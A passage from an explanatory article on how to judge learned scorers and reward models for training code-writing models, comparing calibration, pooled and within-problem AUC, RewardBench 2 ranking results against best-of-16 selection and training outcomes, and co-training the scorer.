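Poor calibration can also be harmless. In the two-bin example, the original scores of 0.9 and 0.3 produce the same advantages as the corrected scores of 0.6 and 0.2 in any group of attempts. Calibration matters more when the developer adds the score to a test result, or when the errors distort the relative spacing of three or more scores.

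The AUC figures have a different problem. Shum and colleagues pooled attempts at all 500 tasks, which can inflate an AUC. An older scorer, from a project called SWE-Gym, had almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on one agent's attempts, 0.776 against 0.783. Yet selecting with it solved 51.2% of tasks, no better than the 51.6% for a single attempt, while SWE-RM reached 62.0%. (The older scorer could also read much less of each attempt.)

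The most direct clue to B's failure is a plot of scores for eight tasks, in which B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failures. B therefore probably rewarded many wrong attempts, as scorer 2 does in the four-program example. A within-problem AUC would measure this better than calibration error or pooled AUC.

### What a ranking check predicts

Checking a scorer's whole ranking might predict its value in training better than checking only its top choice. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use whole-list ranking as a stand-in for usefulness in training. They avoid judging a scorer by training results because these also depend on the starting model and the training method, and some models improve even with random rewards.

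But their evidence for whole-list ranking comes from selection on their natural pools of 16 programs. The rank correlation between the judges' whole-list ranking and their pass rates on those pools was 0.81 for the seven 1.5B judges, 0.62 for the seven 7B judges and 0.98 for the seven 14B judges. These correlations are strong but uncertain, because many of the pass rates were nearly equal. The researchers didn't train a code-writing model with any of the judges, so the correlations don't show how well whole-list ranking predicts a judge's value as a training reward.

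Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured ranking, selection and training together, mostly on tasks other than code. Their benchmark asks a reward model to pick the one good response out of four in most of its categories. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven tasks, including HumanEval Plus. They then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started at an average of 54.1. Six of them show the pattern:

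| Reward model built from | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Malik and colleagues found that the reward models that ranked worst also worked worst as training rewards. But nine reward models from the Tulu family, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, all produced trained models with nearly the same score, between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model that was best at selecting responses was built from a different model, and training with it produced almost no improvement. A reward model worked better in training when it came from the same family as the model it trained and had learned from similar prompts.

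A ranking check can therefore rule out a bad reward, but it can't identify the best of several decent ones. A short training run with each reward, scored on problems with good tests, compares them more directly. The developer should also repeat the ranking check on programs from later in the run, when the scorer may have become less accurate.

Another option is to keep training the scorer alongside the code-writing model. *ExecuCritic* (2026) reports that this approach matched the final accuracy of training on test results alone with about 60% as many steps. The rank correlation between the scorer's ratings and the results of running the programs rose from 0.18 to 0.71 during the run.
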